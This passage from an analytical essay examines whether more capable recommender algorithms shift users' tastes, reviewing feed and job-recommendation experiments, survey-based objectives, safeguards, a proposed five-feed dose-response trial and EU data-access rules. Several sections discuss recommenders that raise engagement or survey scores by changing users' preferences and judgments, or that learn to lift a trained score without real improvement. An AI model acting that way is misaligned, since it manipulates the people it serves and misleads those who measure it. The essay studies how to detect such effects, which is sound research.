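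Optimising for retention may even strengthen the incentive that worries Russell. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning suits retention because feedback on retention arrives late and reflects many interactions. A company that replaces clicks with retention may therefore also replace a myopic system with one that can benefit from changing its users.

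### Alternative feeds on real platforms

Outside researchers can't change a company's objective, but they can rearrange what it shows. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to do this on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their experiment included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants either kept their usual feeds or got one of five alternatives:

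- Two promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also demoted insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both sides to value.
- One added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

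Averaged over all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues take the rise on X as evidence that a feed can become better for society without people using it less. Some of the extra time on X may have come from the other two platforms, since the extension changed all three at once and total use across them fell slightly.

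However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing. The feed with added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two clearest effects, but worsened reported experience by 0.068. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation almost as much, without a significant loss in reported experience. An optimiser rewarded for reducing polarisation might therefore choose the news feed, which one rewarded for good experiences would reject.

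These effects may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and creators had no reason to adapt to the new rankings. The estimates are also quite uncertain, since the final survey had only 3,739 responses.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a separate experiment in which researchers controlled the engagement algorithm too. They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and assigned 2,000 politically partisan Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extremely active users and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

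Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is fairly good evidence that changing the objective can improve a feed without making it less enjoyable. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the study was too short to show whether people would have kept enjoying the diversified feed.

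Neither experiment compared weak and strong versions of the same ranking, so the results support the view that objectives matter but don't show that a better objective makes greater capability safe.

### Job recommendations with better and worse objectives

Job recommendations allow a more systematic test, because economists can specify what makes one useful. A vacancy helps a job seeker only if they want the job and have a chance of getting it. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, combine the two in a model of job search. If a is the probability that someone applies for a vacancy they are shown, and p is the probability that an application succeeds, then the value of showing it is proportional to:

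value = p × [−ln(1 − a)]

The second factor is close to a when a is small. It grows faster than a because the jobs people are most likely to apply for tend to be the ones they would gain most from getting.

Suppose a job seeker has a 10% chance of applying for job A, and an application for A would succeed 2% of the time. For job B, the chances are 5% and 10%. A system that maximises applications shows A, but showing B would help the job seeker more than twice as much, since A is worth 0.0021 on this scale and B is worth 0.0051.

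The researchers worked with the French public employment service to compare algorithms with different objectives. In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each received ten recommendations. One algorithm ranked vacancies by how well they fitted the person's stated criteria, such as occupation, location and pay. Another ranked them by predicted hiring, and three mixed the two in different proportions. An even mix did best on users' ratings and clicks. Its click rate was about 15% higher than that of the ranking by stated criteria.

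A second experiment in June 2023, with 30,973 participants, tested algorithms that came closer to the model's ideal. The researchers used the applications and hires from this experiment to estimate how much each algorithm's recommendations were worth.

| What the algorithm ranked by | Applications, compared with stated criteria | Estimated value to job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | – | Lowest |
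| Predicted hiring, original neural network | No clear gain | Middle |
| Predicted hiring, different learning method | Moderate gain | Middle |
| Improved hiring prediction mixed with stated criteria | Moderate gain | Middle |
| Predicted applications | About double | High |
| Improved hiring prediction, using criteria and predicted applications as inputs | About double | Highest, close to the model's ideal |

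The second and third rows compare two learning methods with the same objective. The newer method led to more applications, but both methods' recommendations were in the same middle group for estimated value. Changing what the algorithm predicted, or the information it used, made a larger difference.

Ranking by stated criteria did worst, which suggests that what people say they want is not always the best objective. The criteria described the job a person wanted but gave little information about their chance of getting it. Ranking by predicted applications worked almost as well as the algorithm closest to the ideal, even though it only predicted behaviour. This is probably because applying for a job takes effort and people consider their chances first, whereas a viewer can let the next video play without deciding anything. Bied and colleagues warn that ranking by applications could do much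 worse where recommendations have more effect on whether people apply.

The estimates of value depend on the model being right. There were too few hires to compare most of the algorithms directly, and nobody measured whether participants ended up better off. The model also omits the possibility that recommending one vacancy to many people lowers each person's chance of getting it.

### When the system can change the answers

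Surveys are harder for users to game than likes or reports, because the platform chooses whom to ask. But a high average score doesn't necessarily mean that people are better served. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the satisfied share rises from 70% to 82%, although nobody's feed has improved. Weighting can correct for users who ignore the survey, but not easily for people who no longer use the app.

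Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could also try different wordings of a survey question until it found an innocuous one whose answers justified a controversial change.

More seriously, a recommender that can shift people's preferences can also shift their judgments of its recommendations. Suppose a viewer would rate science videos 4 out of 5 and angry political videos 2, but would rate the angry videos 5 after watching them for several months. Maximising her later ratings favours showing her angry videos until her answers change. Relying on her original ratings would prevent this, but it would also rule out changes that people welcome, such as the jazz listener's.

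Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should do when it can influence people's preferences. They found that each could either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Better survey data would not solve this, because the difficulty is deciding whether to count a person's judgment from before their preferences changed or after.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Broad attitudes seem hard to change. Platforms at the workshop said that most ranking changes had no detectable effect on overall satisfaction, and changes in outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Answers about single items may be easier to influence. For example, displaying a rating shifted viewers' own ratings towards it. As with clicks, the incentive to change future answers would come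 from a long planning horizon or from selecting algorithms by their long-term survey scores.

### Safeguards

One proposal is that a recommender should make a suggestion only if the user is likely to benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies this to outings, where people pay for the journey even if the destination disappoints them. Under one rule, the system recommends an outing only if the probability that its benefit will at least equal its cost is above a threshold. Suppose a person's enjoyment of a restaurant follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, and getting there costs 7 on the same scale. The trip has a 69% chance of being worthwhile, so the system would suggest it if the threshold were 60% but not if it were 80%. The other rule limits expected regret, which is how much worse the suggestion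 is expected to be than the best available alternative.

In a video app, the rule would weigh a video's benefit against the value of whatever else the person could do with the time, and the feed would have to end when no video passed the test. A company paid by advertisers has an obvious reason not to adopt such a rule. The system would also have to estimate the benefit accurately, and its recommendations might pass the test easily if it had already changed the person's tastes. Uğurel and Yabe study their rules in simulation because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation.

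Other safeguards limit how much the survey model can affect the ranking. In the test by Bakhshi and colleagues, the system boosted a video if the predicted probability of a favourable answer was above 0.76, demoted it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it alone. This reduces the harm from bad predictions but also limits the benefit of the better objective.

Platforms can also give users more control, though few people use it. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. For users at particular risk, a company can change the recommender's objective. YouTube researchers have described a way to reduce the "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing only the average. The company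 then has to decide what is unhealthy, though surveys were supposed to leave that kind of judgment to users.

A company could keep one survey question out of training and use it only to check whether users approve of the results. This would help reveal a model that had learned to raise a score it was trained on without improving anything else. But if the company then kept whichever version scored best on the held-out question, its A/B tests would start selecting for systems that change those answers too.

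## Experiments that could answer the question

Researchers could give groups of people recommenders of several levels of capability, then measure outside the platform whether their tastes and opinions had changed. This would be like a dose-response test, in which drug researchers give groups different doses and check whether the effect grows with the dose. Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Netflix has run an older recommender alongside a newer one, and Kirk and colleagues set a chatbot's warmth at five levels and followed its users for a month. But nobody seems to have compared recommenders at several levels of capability and measured lasting changes in users' preferences.

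### Five feeds and one pool of content

A platform would randomly assign each participant to one of five feeds for about six months. All five feeds would draw from the same pool of posts or videos and have the same interface and number of advertisements.

| Feed | How it orders the pool | What a comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Newest first | – |
| Popularity | What most people engaged with | Ranking by engagement at all |
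| Older personalised model | Each user's predicted engagement, by a method several years old | Personalisation |
| Current model | The same prediction, by the newest method | Accuracy and use of context |
| Long-horizon version | The current model, but scored on total engagement over the following weeks | Planning ahead |

The popularity feed and the two personalised models can be compared by capability, because all three optimise for immediate engagement but differ in how well they predict it. Researchers could measure this capability by testing how accurately each predicts clicks that were not in its training data. The chronological feed does not optimise for engagement, and is included mainly so that the results can be compared with the experiments on X and Facebook.

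Each model would have to keep learning, but only from its own participants' data. A frozen model would get worse as new content arrived, and one that learned from the current model's data would pick up some of what that model had learned. This restriction is a problem for the long-horizon version, because slow changes in taste are hard to detect in data from a few thousand people. The platform could first train that version on years of logs from all its users. Otherwise it might have no effect simply because it had too little data to learn how to change users' tastes.

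The experiment should include both new and returning users. Returning users have already followed accounts that an earlier algorithm suggested, which may be why switching X's algorithm off changed so little. New users don't have that history, but for the first weeks the stronger models have almost no data on them, so they can't do much better than the popularity feed.

### Measuring tastes away from the feed

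Before the trial starts, researchers would offer each participant a neutral menu of perhaps forty podcasts, articles and videos in random order. Participants would choose a few and receive them, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. The researchers would repeat this with new items of the same kinds during the trial, at the end, and three and six months later. They would give everyone a short sample of every item, so that all the groups were equally familiar with the options. At each of these points, a survey company, not the platform, would ask participants about their opinions and tastes.

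After six months, everyone would get the same feed, and the platform would unfollow any accounts that participants had followed because of the trial. Differences that remained months later would be much harder to attribute to what people were currently seeing.

Finally, the researchers would tell participants how each feed worked and how its users' choices had changed compared with the other groups, then ask whether they approved. The researchers could describe only the average change, because nobody can know what one person would have chosen with another feed. Participants would also say before the trial which changes they would welcome, so the researchers could compare those answers with the later ones.

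| Engagement with stronger feeds | Neutral choices months later | Informed users | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No higher | Same in every group | – | The versions were too similar to test anything |
| Higher | Same in every group | Are content with their use | Better matching |
| Higher | Same in every group | Wish they had used it less | Better matching to impulses |
| Higher | Differ between groups | Approve of the change | A preference shift, perhaps a welcome one |
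| Higher | Differ, in the direction that raises engagement | Reject the change | Evidence of manipulation |

Researchers can test whether a shift in users' choices favours the platform by comparing how much viewing each kind of item brings when recommended. Suppose angry politics rises from 10% of neutral choices to 14%, while gardening falls from 20% to 16%. If a recommendation brings six minutes of viewing for angry politics and four for gardening, the items users choose would now bring an average of 0.08 more minutes when recommended. A shift towards gardening would count against Russell's argument.

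Russell's view predicts the last row, with larger shifts in taste from stronger feeds and probably the largest from the long-horizon version. If the current model shifted tastes more than the older one but planning did not increase the shift, unplanned feedback would be the likelier cause. Sceptics expect engagement to rise with each stronger feed and neutral choices to stay the same. The third view is also compatible with stable tastes, but it predicts that people will regret more of their use as the algorithm improves.

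To test the third view properly, the platform would need two more groups, one using the older model and one using the current model, both trained to predict users' considered survey answers instead of engagement. If that view is right, the stronger model should leave people better off than the older one when trained on survey answers, and worse off when trained on engagement.

### How many people it would take

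The X algorithm shifted political views by 0.12 standard deviations. By the usual rule for A/B tests, detecting an effect of that size takes 16/0.12², or about 1,100 people per group. Two versions of an algorithm probably differ less in their effects than an algorithm and a chronological feed do. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 17,800 people per group, or 89,000 for all five feeds. If 20% of people would otherwise choose a certain topic from the menu, a difference of that size would raise the share to 21.2%.

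In the X experiment, the two groups that showed effects had only 626 and 580 people. By the same rule, groups of 600 can reliably detect effects of about 0.16 or more. The published confidence interval is narrower than expected for groups of this size, probably because Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for what they already knew about participants. A dose-response test could gain even more precision by adjusting for people's earlier choices from the menu. If choices before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the required sample would shrink by 0.7², or 49%, to about 9,100 people per group.

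Researchers can also look for a trend across several versions instead of comparing neighbouring ones. If each step from popularity to the current model adds 0.03, the two ends differ by 0.06, which takes about 4,400 people per group to detect. With five versions separated by steps of the same size, a test for a steady rise would need only about 890 per group. But it could miss an effect that peaked at intermediate strength, as attachment to Kirk and colleagues' chatbot did at moderate warmth. Versions several years apart would also be better, since Netflix's improvements over 60 days changed behaviour only slightly.

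Many participants won't answer the last survey. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, about 40% answered it. At that rate, an experiment that needs 17,800 answers per group has to start with about 45,000 people in each. That is a small test for Netflix but a very expensive one for a university. The largest persuasion experiment with chatbots had almost 77,000 participants, but each needed to stay for only one short conversation.

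### What could spoil the result

**People who leave.** Differences this small can appear just because some users quit. Suppose a feed changes nobody's views, but 2% of its users dislike it and quit, and these people are on average 1.5 standard deviations to the left of everyone else. The average among those who remain moves 0.03 standard deviations to the right, which is the effect the researchers are looking for. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues found that selective dropout did not drive their results, but a smaller bias could distort a test for smaller effects. Researchers would need to keep surveying people who had stopped using the platform, which is another reason to contact them through a survey company.

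**Effects can spread between users.** Someone given the more capable recommender may share what it shows them with a friend given the less capable one. If both change as a result, the difference between the groups understates the recommender's effect. Researchers could assign whole towns to one recommender or the other, but people in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. With 1,000 participants per town and 1% of the variation lying between towns, the required number of participants grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, to around 195,000 per group. It would be cheaper to start with a service where users rarely follow one another, such as a podcast app or TipTop.

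A small trial of a recommendation algorithm may underestimate its effect on a whole platform, because creators have little reason to make different videos for a feed that only a few thousand people use. Comparing algorithms requires keeping content fixed, as a small trial does, but to measure how creators respond, a company would have to introduce the algorithm in some countries or languages before others.

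A six-month trial is too short to catch some effects, which take years to appear, as Facebook found when it removed penalties for low-quality content. Six months is a compromise, since a longer trial would catch slower changes but lose more participants.

**Consent.** People who know that a feed might change their tastes may start resisting it, and Cen and colleagues found that listeners changed their behaviour when told how an algorithm worked. Researchers could therefore tell participants that they would get one of several feeds and that the study concerned their interests, then explain the rest afterwards. Many people would probably agree, since 8,363 of the roughly 9,800 active users whom YouGov contacted for the X experiment consented. The long-horizon version raises a harder ethical question, because researchers would be giving participants a feed they suspect changes people. They could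 limit the trial to adults, exclude content about self-harm or extremism, and stop early if participants' wellbeing fell.

### Partial substitutes

| Method | Random assignment | Varies the algorithm's strength | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Yes | Only with researchers' own models | Outside researchers |
| Long-running holdout group | Yes | Yes, along with other features | The platform |
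| Old model kept running | Yes | Yes | The platform |
| Data donation | No | No | Outside researchers, with users' help |

Researchers have used browser extensions mainly to change which kinds of post people see. They could also use them to compare a weaker recommender directly with a stronger one, by training a small model and a large one on the same participants' clicks and using each to reorder people's feeds. But both models would be limited to posts the platform's own ranker had already selected, and extensions generally don't record what people do on their phones.

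With little extra work, companies could run something close to the missing test by adding a neutral menu and a survey to their existing holdouts, in which some users go without a team's new features for months. But those features might include a redesigned screen or different ranking weights, so the two groups could differ in more than the algorithm. Keeping an old model running avoids that problem but takes more work, because engineers have to maintain and retrain a system the company has otherwise abandoned.

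Data donation relies on people's legal right to a copy of what a platform holds about them. The News International's *Research explores how TikTok's recommendation system may influence teen beliefs* describes a Georgia Tech study that collected TikTok archives from more than 10,000 British teenagers. Their viewing histories include late-night scrolling that leaves no public trace. The records can show how a feed and a person changed together, but not which changed the other. Stravato Emes (2026) also notes in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's archives list links and times but not the videos, so researchers lose the content once a link expires.

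### Performative power

Another approach measures how much a platform could change people, whatever it is trying to achieve. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as:

P = the maximum, over every action f the firm could take, of the average over users of E[dist(z, z_f)]

Here z is a user's behaviour now, z_f is what it would be if the firm took action f, such as launching a new ranking model, and dist measures the distance between them. E is the expected value. Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day, and a new algorithm would change this to 20, 20 and 15. The distances are 10, 0 and 15 minutes, so the average distance is 8.3. The average amount watched falls by only 1.7 minutes, because the changes partly cancel out. An ordinary experiment measures only this 1.7-minute fall, but that is still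 useful because the average distance can't be smaller. Any experiment on one algorithm change therefore gives a minimum for performative power.

The definition is relevant to Russell's argument because performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering users towards more predictable behaviour. Hardt and colleagues prove this on the assumption that small changes in behaviour have only small effects on the firm's prediction error, so a firm with little power can do almost as well by training on past data. In their model, personalisation increases a monopoly's power, while competition reduces firms' power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none.

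Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension called Powermeter, which recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. For each search, the extension randomly left the results alone or rearranged them, taking about 40 milliseconds before the page appeared. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also left in the advertisements or shopping boxes that Google normally displays, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. The effect of position was larger on Bing, but less certain because participants rarely used Bing.

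Randomising each search lets 80 people provide tens of thousands of comparisons. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have to assume that the arrangement of one search doesn't affect what a person clicks in another, and a preference shift would break that assumption because its effects carry over. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordering changes behaviour, but it can't show whether it changes tastes. It also compares arrangements of results, not weaker and stronger algorithms.

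The definition can cover the missing test. If the available actions are the five feeds and z is what people choose from a neutral menu three months later, the experiment would give a lower bound on the platform's power over preferences.

### Who could run the test now

The platforms have the models, the users and the logs, and several have worked with academics on large experiments. But a company can change its algorithm during a study, as Meta did in 2020, or decline to publish the result. Outside researchers could build all five feeds on an open network such as Bluesky. Their best model would be much weaker than TikTok's, but they would control every version.

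European law also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and researchers could pay randomly chosen people to switch to it as a comparison group. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted by the EU's data protection authorities, a platform should present the options equally and should stop collecting data to profile users while this feed is on. The platform would therefore have less information about the comparison group, so researchers would have to collect more of the data themselves.

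The EU's Digital Services Act seems to offer researchers more access to data. Its Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request non-public data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or mental health. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data they can request, including individual histories of what people saw, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. Commercial interests don't automatically justify refusing a request. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of services covered at 28, with the three newest due to comply by January 2027.

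The procedure opened in October 2025, but almost a year later it had produced no data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a mid-September conference that regulators had not approved any application under Article 40(4). The Irish regulator decides most cases, because most platforms have their European base there. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their request for TikTok data on the Romanian election, which they filed on the day the portal opened. The regulator rejected it in February on five of seven conditions. They had failed to prove that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

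Even a successful applicant would get only existing data. The Commission's regulation lists non-existence as one valid reason for not supplying data, and nothing in the procedure requires a platform to run a new experiment. If a company had never asked users to choose from a neutral menu, the applicant could not get their answers from it.

Researchers could get round this by recruiting a panel, surveying its members regularly, and asking the platform which version of the algorithm it had randomly assigned to each consenting member. If a platform kept 5% of its users on an older recommender, detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations would take a panel of about 11,700 people, not far above the number of teenagers who donated their TikTok archives. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 187,000.

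Access to public posts under Article 40(12) has improved faster. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster vetting. But public posts don't show who saw them, and researchers need that information to test any recommender.

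Regulators may have more influence over future experiments than researchers do. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of its feed drawing users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. The Greek trade site advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If TikTok had to change its feed in this way and did so for random groups first, researchers could learn a good deal about the effect of changing the algorithm's objective, but less about the effect of making it more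 capable. The Commission is also reviewing the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that it is taking evidence until 22 January 2027, so researchers can ask for a way to commission experiments.

Lawsuits can reveal tests that companies have kept private. During a trial brought by American states in August 2026, the head of Instagram admitted promoting safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few had adopted them in early testing, according to the Khaleej Times' *Meta agrees to pay $16.7 billion settlement to US states* (2026). The proposed settlement ended the trial in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. It provides for an independent auditor, but Nairametrics' *Meta agrees to pay up to $16.7 billion* (2026) describes the auditor's job as monitoring compliance and making recommendations, which does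 not amount to running experiments. Cases brought by school districts and individuals were still pending.

Internal documents from such cases are a selective record, because lawyers look for whatever helps their side. They are still one source researchers can use to check what platforms provide under the Digital Services Act. At a November meeting in Paris, described in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, the Commission's Victor Alamercery acknowledged that platforms themselves supply the data about their own risks. If a document mentions an unpublished long-running test, researchers would also know exactly what to request.
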